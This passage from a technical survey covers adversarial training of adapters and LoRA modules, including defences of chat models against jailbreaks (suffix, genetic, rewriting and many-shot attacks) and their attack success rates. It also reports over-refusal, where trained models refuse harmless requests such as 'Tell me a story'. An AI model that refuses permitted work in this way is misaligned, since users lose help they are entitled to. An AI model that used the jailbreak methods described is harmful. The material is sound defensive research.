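Averaging adapters can still work poorly. *AdapterSoup* (2023) averages adapters trained on different domains so that a model can handle a new one, and its preliminary experiments gave poor results when the adapters started from different random seeds. One possible cause is that two adapters can compute the same function with their hidden units in different orders. Suppose an adapter has two hidden units, the first copying feature 1 to output 1 and the second copying feature 2 to output 2, and another adapter has the same units in the opposite order. In their average, each unit reads half of each feature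 and writes half its value to each output. For the input $(1, -1)$, ignoring the nonlinearity, both adapters add $(1, -1)$, but their average adds $(0, 0)$. Starting the clean and adversarial adapters from the same values makes this mismatch less likely.

Adapters for unrelated tasks also mix poorly. Nguyen and Le (2024), in *Generalizability of Mixture of Domain-Specific Adapters*, trained adapters for 13 classification tasks and tested all 53,248 combinations of a target task with other adapters. Averaging all 13 in RoBERTa lowered accuracy by 11.9 points on clean text and by 12.0 points under TextFooler. The loss on clean text ranged from 4.2 points on QNLI to 21.7 on RCT.

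Nguyen and Le attribute the loss to weights with opposite signs. If one adapter has a weight of 0.4 and another has −0.4 in the same position, the average is zero and what both adapters learned there is lost. Adapters with more such conflicts tended to perform worse when mixed, although this correlation doesn't prove that the conflicts cause the loss. They advise mixing at most three adapters, which lowered scores by less than 3 points on several tasks and occasionally raised them. None of their 13 adapters had adversarial training. The adapters in AdpMixup all serve one task, which should reduce the conflict, but there may still be a practical limit on how many known attacks it can handle.

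### Results on known attacks

Nguyen and Le tested AdpMixup on five two-way classification tasks: MRPC (whether two sentences mean the same), QNLI, RTE, SST-2 and IMDB. They used four attacks that replace words (TextFooler, PWWS, BAE and PSO) and two that they class as character-based (DeepWordBug and TextBugger). The adapters had a width of 256 in BERT-base and 64 in RoBERTa-large. Each cell below gives clean accuracy and then adversarial accuracy, averaged over the five datasets, with the adversarial adapter trained on the same attack used in the test. "Equal averaging" gives the clean and adversarial adapters the same weight for every input.

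| Method | RoBERTa, word attacks | RoBERTa, character attacks | BERT, word attacks | BERT, character attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text only | 91.7 / 49.7 | 91.7 / 59.3 | 84.0 / 50.0 | 84.0 / 50.6 |
| Adversarial text only | 55.7 / 69.8 | 53.1 / 78.7 | 61.3 / 69.2 | 50.0 / 73.2 |
| Joint training | 89.8 / 65.6 | 89.2 / 71.6 | 81.8 / 61.1 | 82.3 / 66.9 |
| Whole models averaged | 77.1 / 59.8 | 69.2 / 64.8 | 70.0 / 54.4 | 67.4 / 57.4 |
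| Equal averaging of adapters | 90.6 / 66.7 | 90.4 / 72.9 | 82.4 / 64.6 | 82.3 / 70.2 |
| AdpMixup | 91.6 / 71.4 | 91.8 / 76.6 | 83.2 / 66.4 | 83.1 / 71.0 |

AdpMixup kept almost all the clean accuracy of ordinary training and raised adversarial accuracy by 16 to 22 points. Against word attacks on RoBERTa, it beat joint training by 1.8 points on clean text and 5.8 on adversarial text. These figures are averages, and results varied widely across datasets. The adversarial scores also seem to come from fixed adversarial sets rather than fresh attacks on the mixed model, which may make the defences look stronger than they are.

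Choosing $\beta$ separately for each input, rather than averaging the weights equally, helped RoBERTa more than BERT. It raised adversarial accuracy against word attacks by 4.7 points on RoBERTa and 1.8 on BERT, and against character attacks by 3.7 and 0.8 points. Nguyen and Le suggest that BERT's wider adapters may be the reason, since the clean and adversarial models then share a smaller fraction of their weights. They did not vary the width within one model, and RoBERTa-large differs from BERT-base in much more than its adapters.

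The comparison with joint training doesn't include a single bottleneck adapter trained on clean and adversarial text together. The baselines with one set of weights were probably fully fine-tuned, because the clean-only RoBERTa has exactly the same clean accuracy on all five datasets as the fully fine-tuned RoBERTa in the earlier version. Some of AdpMixup's lead over joint training could therefore come from using adapters rather than from training two of them and mixing their weights.

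Models trained only on adversarial text performed very poorly on clean text. On SST-2, RoBERTa scored 51.0% on clean text after training on TextFooler examples, which is about chance, and BERT scored 19.3% after training on PWWS examples, which is far below chance. One possible explanation is that an ordinary classifier had mislabeled every adversarial example in the training set, so the model learned to give the opposite label to the one the wording suggests. Using a mixture with a low $\beta$ on clean text therefore risks low accuracy.

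In RoBERTa's defence against TextFooler, $\beta$ averaged 0.58 for MRPC and 0.62 for QNLI, with spreads of 0.39 and 0.36. Nguyen and Le call these spreads variances, but values between 0 and 1 cannot have a variance above 0.25, so they must be standard deviations. Both are larger than the 0.29 expected if the values were spread evenly from 0 to 1, so many coefficients were probably close to 0 or 1. This would mean that AdpMixup often relied mostly on one adapter instead of blending them.

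Nguyen and Le also compared AdpMixup with AMDA, which applies mixup to clean and adversarial training texts. When both methods were trained on TextFooler examples, each averaged 79.3% across clean and adversarial accuracy. Against PSO, an attack not used in training, AdpMixup had an adversarial accuracy of 64.2% and AMDA 62.5%. The scores match those for MRPC, which has only 408 test examples, so the difference is about seven examples. AdpMixup's main advantage over AMDA is that adding an attack does not require retraining everything.

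### Results on unfamiliar attacks

To test whether the defence works against attacks that were not in its training data, Nguyen and Le trained the adversarial adapter on one word attack and tested it on another, using eight pairs of attacks. Averaged over these pairs, RoBERTa's adversarial accuracy was 49.7% with clean training, 60.4% with joint training, 64.7% with equal averaging and 65.7% with AdpMixup. BERT's figures, in the same order, were 49.9%, 55.0%, 59.1% and 60.3%.

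Most of this protection remains without a separate $\beta$ for each input. On RoBERTa, choosing $\beta$ from entropy added 4.7 points on known word attacks, but only 1.0 on unfamiliar ones and 1.0 on clean text. The adversarial adapter may be less confident on examples from an attack it has not seen, which would make its entropy a weaker signal for choosing $\beta$.

Protection also carried over between kinds of attack. Adapters trained on character attacks raised RoBERTa's average accuracy on word attacks from 49.7% to 62.1%. Adapters trained on word attacks raised its accuracy on character attacks by less, from 59.3% to 65.3%. Nguyen and Le conclude that training on character attacks protects better against unfamiliar attacks, but on BERT the gains were about 12 points in both directions. One summary figure gives 65.4% for joint training on character attacks under PWWS, which is probably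 a misprint because the detailed results, 61.4% and 59.4%, average 60.4%. The higher number makes joint training appear to beat AdpMixup, which scored 64.4%.

The next table shows the defence's results when one, two or three word-level attacks were known and it was tested against a different one. Each cell again gives clean accuracy, then adversarial accuracy.

| Known attacks | AdpMixup, RoBERTa | Equal averaging, RoBERTa | Joint training, RoBERTa | AdpMixup, BERT |
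|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.6 / 65.7 | 90.6 / 64.7 | 89.9 / 60.4 | 83.3 / 60.3 |
| 2 | 89.6 / 68.0 | 87.3 / 62.1 | 90.2 / 61.4 | 80.3 / 60.8 |
| 3 | 91.6 / 69.1 | 76.4 / 59.8 | 86.1 / 64.0 | 83.6 / 63.5 |

In their discussion, Nguyen and Le give RoBERTa's improvement as 65.8%, 66.8% and 68.6%, but those are the results for the model trained only on adversarial text. AdpMixup's results in the table are 65.7%, 68.0% and 69.1%, which still support the conclusion that more known attacks help. The dips in clean accuracy with two known attacks also look like misprints, because the detailed results average 91.6% for RoBERTa and 83.3% for BERT. RoBERTa's adversarial averages are slightly lower in the detailed results than in the table, at 67.5% with two known attacks and 68.7% with three.

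Equal averaging became worse as the number of attacks grew, with clean accuracy falling from 90.6% to 76.4%. If every adapter has the same weight, the clean adapter's share falls from a half with one known attack to a quarter with three, which would explain much of the drop. A fairer fixed mixture would keep the clean adapter's share at one half. AdpMixup avoids the problem because the clean adapter's share is the average of the coefficients, however many attacks there are.

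The coefficients can also give a clue to the kind of attack. Across 100 test examples from each attack, Nguyen and Le found that adapters trained on word attacks received more weight when the test attack replaced words, as did adapters trained on character attacks when it changed characters. They propose using this pattern to identify unknown attacks. Because the pattern is based on averages, it is weak evidence about any single message.

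### The cost of mixing for every input

Storage and training requirements stay low because each known attack needs only one more adapter. The computation needed to classify text grows faster. For each text, AdpMixup runs the network once with the clean adapter, once with each adversarial adapter to measure its entropy, and once with the mixed adapter. With $m$ known attacks, that makes $m + 2$ passes, or five for three attacks. Equal averaging needs only one pass because the operator can compute the average in advance. AdpMixup also gives each text its own mixing weights, so an ordinary implementation cannot run the final pass for a whole batch with one shared adapter.

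To reduce computation, Nguyen and Le propose running the clean adapter first and computing the coefficient from its entropy alone. If the coefficient is below 0.4, the method flags the text as suspicious and runs the full procedure. Otherwise it uses only the clean adapter. In a test on RoBERTa with 1,000 inputs, 15% of them adversarial, the full procedure ran on at most about 30% of the inputs, and accuracy fell from 88.3% to 85.6%.

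The shortcut had a false negative rate of 0.25, so it treated about 38 of the 150 adversarial texts as clean. If it flagged 300 texts, about 188 of them were clean. With three known attacks, the shortcut would average $1 + 0.3 \times 4 = 2.2$ passes per text, compared with five for the full procedure. Nguyen and Le estimate $0.3m$ passes for $m$ attacks, or 0.9 for three, which leaves out the first pass that every text needs.

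The shortcut's loss of 2.7 points is large compared with what the method gains. For a mix of 85% clean and 15% adversarial text, the earlier averages for word attacks give 85.4% for clean training, 87.0% for equal averaging and 88.6% for AdpMixup. The last figure is close to the measured 88.3%, so the comparison seems reasonable. With the shortcut, AdpMixup's 85.6% would be almost no better than having no defence, and equal averaging would be more accurate and need less computation. A different threshold might do better, but an operator should choose it on validation data with a realistic share of attacks.

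### Later work on merging and routing

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated or directly extended AdpMixup. In 2026, Cohen and colleagues still described adversarial training of small modules as "less studied".

The most similar work on text is *Locket* (2025), which merges LoRA modules to lock certain abilities of a language model, such as solving mathematics problems, against users who try to unlock them with jailbreak prompts. It trains each rank-64 module with 16 steps of PGD, perturbing the word vectors and the activations in four layers. The merged modules are limited by a scaling threshold, which ranges from 0.5 to 0.9 for different abilities of one model. After tuning, the threshold stays the same for every input. The tuning used 100 examples from each test set, so the reported results may be slightly optimistic.

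Two other text methods change how the model is trained rather than how weights are mixed. Wu et al. (2025), in *Improving Text Processing via Adversarial Low-Rank Adaptation*, perturb the LoRA parameters and train the module to perform consistently despite the perturbations. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* combines several kinds of adversarial training and tests whether the protection extends to attacks not used in training, which earlier work rarely did.

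Mixtures that depend on the input are more common for images. *MoAPT* (2025) trains several adversarial prompts for models that match images with text, then uses a small trained network called a router to set the prompts' weights for each image. A router could also replace AdpMixup's entropy formula, since it might learn to detect altered text even when the clean adapter is confident. *Mixture of Adversarial LoRAs* and *Hyper adversarial tuning for boosting adversarial robustness* also merge several robust LoRA modules in image models.

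*Optimizing Robustness and Accuracy in Mixture of Experts* (2025) identifies a weakness in networks where a router sends each input to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. Ordinary adversarial training can leave some experts vulnerable, and the whole network fails whenever the router picks one of them. AdpMixup has a similar weakness because its clean adapter is vulnerable by design. An attacker only has to find an altered text that fools the clean adapter and keeps $\beta$ close to 1. The study addresses the problem by penalising each expert when a perturbation changes its output. The equivalent for AdpMixup would be to give the clean adapter some adversarial training, which would probably reduce clean accuracy somewhat.

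## Training low-rank adapters of text-generating models

A model that writes text has no single correct label. Some attacks on such models seek a harmful answer that the model should refuse to give. Others only make the answer worse, for example by causing a mistake in a summary, and ordinary typing errors can do the same. Training against either needs a reference answer $y$ in place of the label. The loss measures how unlikely the model finds that answer, one token (word or word-piece) at a time:

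$$-\log p(y\mid x) = -\sum_t \log p(y_t\mid x,\, y_{<t})$$

For harmful requests, the attack success rate is the share that get a harmful answer, usually as judged by a second model. The studies below train LoRA modules, which add low-rank corrections to the frozen weights.

### Refusal under embedding perturbations

Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, trained LoRA on every linear layer of five chat models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Their main method, CAT, takes ten gradient steps to perturb the word vectors $X$ of a harmful request. An attack on a classifier usually lowers the probability of the correct label. This one raises the probability of a particular harmful answer $y_h$:

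$$\delta^{*} = \arg\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon}\; \log p(y_h\mid X+\delta)$$

Each token's vector has its own limit $\epsilon$, set relative to the average vector length. In FreeLB, one limit covers the whole sentence.

The LoRA weights are then trained to minimise a loss with three terms:

$$-0.5\log p(y_s\mid X+\delta^{*}) \;+\; 0.5\log p(y_h\mid X+\delta^{*}) \;-\; \log p(y_u\mid x_u)$$

The first term makes a refusal $y_s$ more likely, and the second makes the harmful answer less likely. The third preserves usefulness by training on ordinary conversations, where $x_u$ is a harmless request and $y_u$ is a good answer. It serves the same purpose as the clean term in a classifier's mixed objective. Training used seven ordinary examples for each harmful one, and the refusal was always "Sorry, I can't do that."

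Suppose the average log-probabilities per token are −2.0 for the refusal, −0.3 for the harmful answer and −1.2 for the useful answer. The loss is $1.0 - 0.15 + 1.2 = 2.05$. If training moves them to −0.5, −4.0 and −1.3, the loss is $0.25 - 2.0 + 1.3 = -0.45$. The harmful-answer term, which has no lower bound, accounts for 1.85 of the 2.5-point fall.

Xhonneux and colleagues found that this term tended to dominate training, and that models with a very high loss on it stopped answering harmless requests. They therefore almost switch off each of the first two terms once it passes a cut-off. The inequality in their printed formula is reversed, so the formula as written would almost switch off a term until it reached the cut-off.

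A second method, CAPO, needs no ordinary conversations. It compares the model being trained, $p_\phi$, with the original model, $p_0$:

$$\left(\log\frac{p_\phi(y_s\mid X+\delta^{*})}{p_0(y_s\mid X)} - \log\frac{p_\phi(y_h\mid X+\delta^{*})}{p_0(y_h\mid X)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^{2}$$

Here $\beta$ is a parameter of the loss, unrelated to the mixing coefficient. With $\beta = 0.25$ the target is 2, so the goal of training is to raise the ratio of the refusal's probability to the harmful answer's probability to about 7.4 times its value in the original model, and no higher. The paper puts a minus sign in front of the square, which would push the model away from the target. Switching off the LoRA module gives $p_0$, so training needs only one copy of the network.

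The table shows the results on 40 harmful requests, so each request counts for 2.5 points. The suffix attack appends optimised text to the request, the genetic attack evolves whole prompts, and the rewriting attack uses another language model to rephrase the request repeatedly. MT-Bench uses a language model to grade open-ended answers.

| Model | Training | Harmless requests answered (%) | MT-Bench (of 10) | Suffix attack success (%) | Genetic attack success (%) | Rewriting attack success (%) |
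|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | None | 100 | 5.76 | 70 | 12.5 | 27.5 |
| Gemma-2B | CAT | 100 | 4.64 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| Gemma-2B | CAPO | 100 | 4.58 | 17.5 | 5 | 12.5 |
| Phi-3-Mini | None | 97.5 | 8.14 | 25 | 12.5 | 40 |
| Phi-3-Mini | CAT | 65 | 7.39 | 5 | 2.5 | 40 |
| Phi-3-Mini | CAPO | 90 | 7.53 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral-7B | None | 100 | 6.74 | 87.5 | 65 | 90 |
| Mistral-7B | CAT | 100 | 5.81 | 17.5 | 0 | 77.5 |
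| Zephyr-7B | None | 100 | 7.28 | 75 | 60 | 87.5 |
| Zephyr-7B | CAT | 99 | 5.51 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Llama-2-7B | None | 97.5 | 6.27 | 42.5 | 10 | 0 |
| Llama-2-7B | CAT | 95 | 6.04 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Training on embedding perturbations protected well against the suffix and genetic attacks, even though it included neither. It was less reliable against rewriting attacks, against which CAT did not help Phi-3-Mini and helped Mistral only a little. Xhonneux and colleagues claim complete robustness for Phi-3-Mini with CAPO, but their appendix reports a 17.5% success rate for an attack that puts 64 examples of compliance before the request.

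They also report that a model's loss under the embedding attack predicts its loss under the suffix attack, with a correlation of 0.99. Their p-value of 0.0075 is what four data points would produce at that correlation, so this is weak evidence for using one attack to predict the other.

As their best control, they trained with the CAPO loss but no perturbation. This lowered the suffix attack's success rate on Gemma by only 2.5 points, or one request, compared with 52.5 points for full CAPO. Fine-tuning a LoRA module to refuse was therefore not enough without the perturbations. A single larger ascent step worked at least as well as ten, lowering the success rate by 62.5 points, but Gemma lost slightly more accuracy on multiple-choice tests.

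Xhonneux and colleagues estimate that R2D2, an earlier method that trains on suffix attacks, needs at least 299 times as much computation as CAT and CAPO. R2D2 takes 2,570 forward and backward passes to make one adversarial example, while CAT and CAPO take 20. The estimate counts only passes, so none of the estimated saving comes from LoRA.

### Over-refusal

A model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero, so any claim of robustness also needs a measure of over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Over-refusal corresponds to lost clean accuracy in a classifier.

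Ordinary benchmarks can miss a model's refusal of harmless requests. MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions, is normally run without the chat template, the markers for the start of each turn in a conversation. The version of Zephyr trained with R2D2 scored 61.7% on MMLU, slightly above the original Zephyr's 60.3%, but answered only 42.5% of 40 harmless requests that Xhonneux and colleagues had written as commands, like the harmful requests in the training data. It refused "Tell me a story" but answered when the same request began with "Could you please". Polite wording also got it to answer a harmful request, so it had partly learned to refuse requests because they were phrased as commands.

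CAT looks far better than R2D2 on those 40 requests, but its advantage is smaller on a larger test. When Xhonneux and colleagues asked 5,700 MMLU questions using the chat template, the original Zephyr refused none, the CAT version refused 217 and the R2D2 version refused 308.

### Combining paraphrases with perturbations

*MixAT* (2025) extends CAT by rewording a harmful request before perturbing its word vectors. If $R(x)$ is a set of paraphrases of the request $x$ and $E$ gives the word vectors of a text, the training attack searches

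$$\{\,E(x')+\delta \;:\; x'\in R(x),\ \|\delta\|\le\epsilon\,\}$$

A small perturbation cannot reach most rewordings, so starting from a paraphrase lets the attack cover regions that CAT does not reach. By default, half the training batches use paraphrases, drawn at random from 40 persuasion strategies, and the other half use the original requests. The method otherwise keeps CAT's losses and general set-up, including LoRA.

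*MixAT* also introduces a stricter measure, the share of requests on which at least one of several attacks succeeds. Different attacks succeed on different requests. For example, no single attack succeeded on more than 55% of requests against a retrained CAT version of Zephyr, but at least one succeeded on 67.5%. The next table gives this worst-case rate for 40 harmful requests and the share of 250 harmless requests that the model answered. The harmless requests come from XSTest, which tests for over-refusal.

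| Model | No defence | CAT | Paraphrases only | MixAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 100 / 98.8 | 67.5 / 50.0 | 77.5 / 94.0 | 15.0 / 74.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 90.0 / 98.0 | 82.5 / 48.4 | 70.0 / 84.4 | 25.0 / 40.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100 / 99.2 | 92.5 / 52.4 | 85.0 / 71.6 | 15.0 / 40.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 100 / 98.8 | 82.5 / 42.0 | 100 / 92.0 | 7.5 / 47.2 |

MixAT is much more robust than CAT at a similar rate of over-refusal, but that rate is high, with three of the four models refusing more than half of the harmless requests. MT-Bench scores fell by 7 to 23 points out of 100, while multiple-choice scores hardly changed. The paper's claim of the best trade-off between robustness and usefulness is therefore fair when compared with CAT, but few operators would accept a chat model that refuses this often.

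Robustness may not always bring the same amount of over-refusal, though. Three MixAT runs on Zephyr with different random seeds all had a worst-case rate of 12.5%, but they answered 62.8%, 74.0% and 88.4% of the XSTest requests. Training several modules and keeping the one that refuses least could recover a good deal of usefulness, provided the operator chooses it using separate validation requests. One run that used paraphrases in every batch also looked promising. It answered 93.6% of harmless requests with the same worst-case rate of 12.5%, but a single result could be due to chance.

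Attack success rates also vary between runs. Three runs of the rewriting attack against one CAT module succeeded on 42.5%, 17.5% and 5.0% of requests, which makes the 10% that Xhonneux and colleagues report for Zephyr hard to interpret. MixAT's results varied less. On a larger set of 240 requests, without the suffix attack, its worst-case attack success rate was 6.7%, compared with zero on the original 40.

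Remaking the adversarial examples during training, rather than making them only from the original model, cut the worst-case rate by about half, from 25% to 12.5% on Zephyr and from 52.5% to 25% on Llama-3. This is consistent with the argument for remaking examples as a classifier's adapter changes.

Suffix attacks remained MixAT's main weakness, with success rates of 12.5% on Zephyr and 22.5% on Llama-3. Adding a small share of suffix examples to training cut both to 2.5%, but training Zephyr then took 16 hours instead of about two. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) later used the theory of in-context learning (a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt) to analyse training on embedding perturbations.

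### Degraded answers and the segment-level study

Embedding perturbations have had mixed effects on the quality of ordinary answers. Cohen and colleagues trained LoRA adapters with FreeLB on 200 examples from each of two question-answering datasets. On TweetQA, Llama-2-7B's F1 score rose from 68.1 to 76.6 on clean text and from 51.6 to 60.6 on text with deleted characters. On SQuAD, Llama-3.2-1B's share of exactly correct answers fell from 58.9% to 57.0% on clean text and from 47.3% to 44.0% on text with words replaced by similar-sounding ones.

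A longer answer can also go wrong in one place while the rest stays the same. In *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed S²R², a training method for this problem, and tested it on summaries. S²R² alters an article with typing errors, deleted words, synonyms or a paraphrase, then compares the model's internal features for the clean and altered versions, one segment of the summary at a time. A segment is the text between punctuation marks.

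The method matches the two sets of segments with optimal transport, which finds the pairing with the lowest total cost. The cost of a pair is one minus the cosine similarity of its features. Each of the $U$ segments in the clean version then has a drift $d_u$, and the training loss includes

$$\frac{1}{U}\sum_{u} d_u \;+\; \frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_{u} e^{\beta d_u}$$

The first term is the average drift. The second is a smooth version of the maximum, and a larger $\beta$ makes it depend more on the worst segment. With drifts of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.40 and $\beta = 10$, the average is 0.15 and the second term is about 0.405. A small reduction in the third drift lowers the loss about 3.6 times as much as an equal reduction in the first, so training concentrates on the segment that changed most.

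The matching step may change little in practice. During training, the model receives the same reference summary for both versions of the article, so the segments are already the same and in the same order.

S²R² also penalises the size of the LoRA matrices:

$$\sum_{\text{layers}}\;\sum_{\text{query, key}} \|B\|_F\,\|A\|_F$$

A change $e$ in a layer's input adds $BAe$ to the output through the LoRA module, so a smaller $BA$ amplifies the change less. This defence is one of the few here that use LoRA's structure. It samples alterations without searching for damaging ones, so it is not adversarial training in the strict sense.

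Li and colleagues compared S²R² with SMART, an existing method that penalises changes in the model's output as a whole. Both methods were used to train LoRA adapters. The main score measures how much the summary changes when the article is altered, combining changes in meaning (weight 0.8), word overlap with the reference summary (0.1) and wording (0.1). A lower score is better.

| Trained on | Tested on | Model | SMART | S²R² |
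|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | CNN/DailyMail | BART-base | 0.182 | 0.197 |
| XSum | XSum | BART-base | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| PubMed | PubMed | Flan-T5-base | 0.556 | 0.236 |
| PubMed | PubMed | Mistral-7B | 0.442 | 0.495 |
| CNN/DailyMail | PubMed | BART-base | 0.333 | 0.194 |
| XSum | CNN/DailyMail | BART-base | 0.339 | 0.270 |

The 0.495 for Mistral comes from applying the formula to the published components. Li and colleagues report 0.442, the same as SMART's score. With the corrected figure, S²R² did worse than SMART in two of the four ordinary tests, tied in one and did much better in the other. It also did better in both tests on a dataset it had not been trained on.

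All three measures apply to whole summaries. The study uses segments in training but never reports whether the worst segment drifted less, so the central claim remains untested.

The main result is that S²R² loses 81% less word overlap than SMART on CNN/DailyMail. This figure uses an average loss of 0.12% for S²R², but the three losses reported are 0.06%, 0.15% and 0.57%, which average 0.26%. The 0.12% average fits if the first two were really small gains. If all three are losses, the reduction is about 60%, and SMART's loss was only 0.65%.

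The large improvement with Flan-T5 is also doubtful. When typing errors were added to the article, the summary's overlap with the reference fell by 32%, compared with 5% for SMART, although less than 8% of the summary's words changed. Li and colleagues suggest that valid paraphrasing may explain part of the fall, but too few words changed for it to explain much. The original summaries may have overlapped so little with the references that losing a few matching words caused a large percentage fall.

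They don't report overlap scores for summaries of unaltered articles, which would settle this. A model that wrote the same summary for every article would get a perfect consistency score, just as a model that refuses every request gets a perfect score for resisting attacks.

### What LoRA itself contributes

Most of these results don't show whether LoRA helps or hurts robustness. Xhonneux and colleagues chose it because full fine-tuning would take too much computation, and stored the frozen weights at 4 bits to save more memory. Li and colleagues used it for every method they compared. Neither these two studies nor the main comparisons in *MixAT* included full fine-tuning or varied the rank. Comparing their results with R2D2 doesn't isolate LoRA's effect, because R2D2 started from a different model and used a different attack in training.

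The most direct evidence about the module comes from scaling it after training. *MixAT* multiplies the LoRA correction by a constant $\lambda$, so the weights become

$$W_0 + \lambda BA$$

At $\lambda = 0$ the model is the original Zephyr, and at $\lambda = 1$ it has the full defence. Attack success fell as $\lambda$ rose, but over-refusal became a serious problem above 1. Values between 0.5 and 1 kept good robustness with little loss of usefulness. An operator can therefore adjust the trade-off without retraining by changing $\lambda$, much as one can change $\beta$ when AdpMixup mixes clean and adversarial adapters. $\lambda$ should multiply only one of the adapter's two matrices, since halving both would leave a quarter of the correction.

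This experiment shows that the correction causes both the robustness and the refusals. It doesn't show that a low-rank correction is better than a full one, because an operator could scale the weight changes from full fine-tuning in the same way. LoRA only reduces the storage and computation that the scaling requires.

Using 4-bit weights to save memory can affect the results. With 4-bit weights in both training and testing, the worst-case rate on Zephyr was 15.0% for MixAT and 67.5% for CAT. With full-precision weights in both, the rates were 22.5% and 90.0%. These may be single runs, but the differences are a good reason to test a module on the exact version of the frozen model that will be deployed.

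*MixAT* also roughly compares its LoRA module with another small module, a fixed defensive prompt placed before every request. On Llama-3, the worst-case rate was 72.5% with the better of two published prompts and 25.0% with the LoRA module. The model answered 72.0% of the harmless requests with the prompt and 40.0% with the LoRA module. The two defences were trained differently, so these differences cannot be attributed to the type of module alone.

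The only direct comparison of LoRA with full fine-tuning is Cohen and colleagues' test on Banking77, where adversarial training helped LoRA far more. That test used a classifier with little training data and measured only the effect of random word noise. A similar test on a text generator would keep CAT's attack, losses and data the same while training LoRA at several ranks and, separately, all the weights. Gemma-2B, which has about 2.5 billion parameters, is small enough for this. At 16 bytes per parameter for the weights, gradients and optimizer, full fine-tuning needs roughly 40 gigabytes before counting intermediate results, and Xhonneux and colleagues had processors with 80 gigabytes of memory.

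## How the vision methods differ

Vision researchers have often compared training a small module with training a whole network against the same attack, which text studies rarely do. Most of their networks are vision transformers (ViTs), which cut an image into square patches, turn each patch into a vector, and pass the vectors through layers like BERT's. Bottleneck adapters, LoRA and prefixes therefore work in them with little change. However, the attacks are very different from those on text, and a network with a vision "adapter" may have no frozen weights.

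### Pixel bounds and AutoAttack

An image is a grid of numbers, and an attacker can change all of them slightly. The usual limit applies to each number separately:

$$\max_i |\delta_i| \le \epsilon$$

Image files normally store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a bound of 8/255 lets each value change by at most 8. For example, a value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 such values, and the attack may change every one, yet a person will rarely notice.

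In vision, PGD follows the gradient to find a damaging change, as it does with word vectors, but the result is an image someone could send. The training and test attacks can therefore search the same set of inputs, whereas embedding perturbations and word substitutions search different sets.

PGD's strength depends on settings such as the number of steps, so a poorly tuned attack can make a weak defence look strong. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published AutoAttack in 2020 to remove most of these choices. It combines four attacks:

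- a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size;
- a second version that uses a different loss and aims for particular wrong classes;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the prediction;
- Square Attack, which changes square regions at random and needs only the model's scores, not its gradients.

An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail. Square Attack is included partly to detect defences that only make the gradients useless.

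The choice of attack can change which method looks best. *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning* (Hua, Gu and colleagues, 2023) compared six ways of fine-tuning on Stanford Dogs, a dataset of dog breeds, with a bound of 8/255. Under ten steps of PGD, training only the final layer came first with 45.5%, ahead of bottleneck adapters with 42.2%. Under AutoAttack, the adapters came first with 36.3%, and training only the final layer dropped to fifth with 30.9%.

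### One network with two tokens

Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal (2022), in *Revisiting Adapters with Adversarial Training*, trained one vision transformer on clean and adversarial images together. The network, ViT-B16, has 86 million parameters, and its task was to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. The loss resembles the mixed objective for text classifiers, but each kind of image has a few parameters of its own:

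$$\alpha\, L(\psi, \phi_{clean}, x, y) + (1-\alpha)\max_{\delta\in S} L(\psi, \phi_{adv}, x+\delta, y)$$

Here $\psi$ denotes the parameters shared between clean and adversarial images. Rebuffi and colleagues train $\psi$ from scratch for 300 epochs, so no part of the network is frozen. They call $\phi_{clean}$ and $\phi_{adv}$ adapters because these are the only parameters specific to one kind of image.

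Their smallest adapter is the classification token, a trainable vector of 768 numbers that the network processes alongside the patches. The final classifier averages the patch vectors without the token, so the token can affect the prediction only through attention. The token works like a prefix of length one at the input.

The table gives accuracy on ImageNet with a bound of 4/255. Training used two PGD steps and testing used 40.

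| Training | Clean (%) | Under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 82.64 | 0 |
| Adversarial images only | 76.88 | 56.19 |
| Both, all parameters shared | 82.37 | 0 |
| Both, $\alpha = 0.5$, using the clean token | 83.56 | 0.01 |
| Both, $\alpha = 0.5$, using the adversarial token | 77.69 | 49.87 |
| Both, $\alpha = 0.4$, using the clean token | 83.76 | – |
| Both, $\alpha = 0.4$, using the adversarial token | 78.25 | 52.19 |

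The best clean accuracy, 83.76%, is 1.12 points above ordinary training. Adversarial images acted as a regulariser, much as embedding perturbations did for BERT on GLUE. But the network needs one token to reach 83.76% clean accuracy and another to reach 52.19% under attack, so it cannot reach both at the same time. With the clean token, the $\alpha = 0.5$ network had almost no robustness, even though its shared weights were trained on adversarial images throughout.

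With the adversarial token, the better network was 1.4 points more accurate than ordinary adversarial training on clean inputs and 4.0 points less accurate under attack. The gap under attack was slightly larger when AutoAttack was combined with another targeted attack, with 49.55% accuracy for the token and 54.15% for ordinary adversarial training. Ordinary adversarial training is still the better choice when only robustness matters.

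An earlier method, AdvProp, gave clean and adversarial images separate batch-normalisation layers, on the theory that the two kinds of image need separate statistics. Rebuffi and colleagues found that separate trainable scales and offsets were enough, even with shared statistics. Larger adapters helped little. Separate patch-embedding layers, with 591,000 parameters, gave an accuracy of 83.51% on clean images and 50.69% under attack at $\alpha = 0.5$.

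The zero for fully shared training may not be a general rule. Rebuffi and colleagues describe it as catastrophic overfitting, in which a network learns to resist the weak attack used in training but not stronger ones. Training with one-step attacks failed in the same way, even with separate tokens. In Nguyen and Le's text experiments, however, joint training with shared weights raised adversarial accuracy.

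These few parameters can switch the network's behaviour because the other 86 million have been trained to respond to them. A frozen network has had no such training, and PlugAT's five input vectors, used alone, gave a frozen BERT classifier very little protection. Rebuffi and colleagues found a similar limit when they moved their trained network to five smaller datasets. Training only the token and the final classifier gave an average clean accuracy of at most 80.70%, compared with 88.40% for training all the weights.

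### Averaging the tokens

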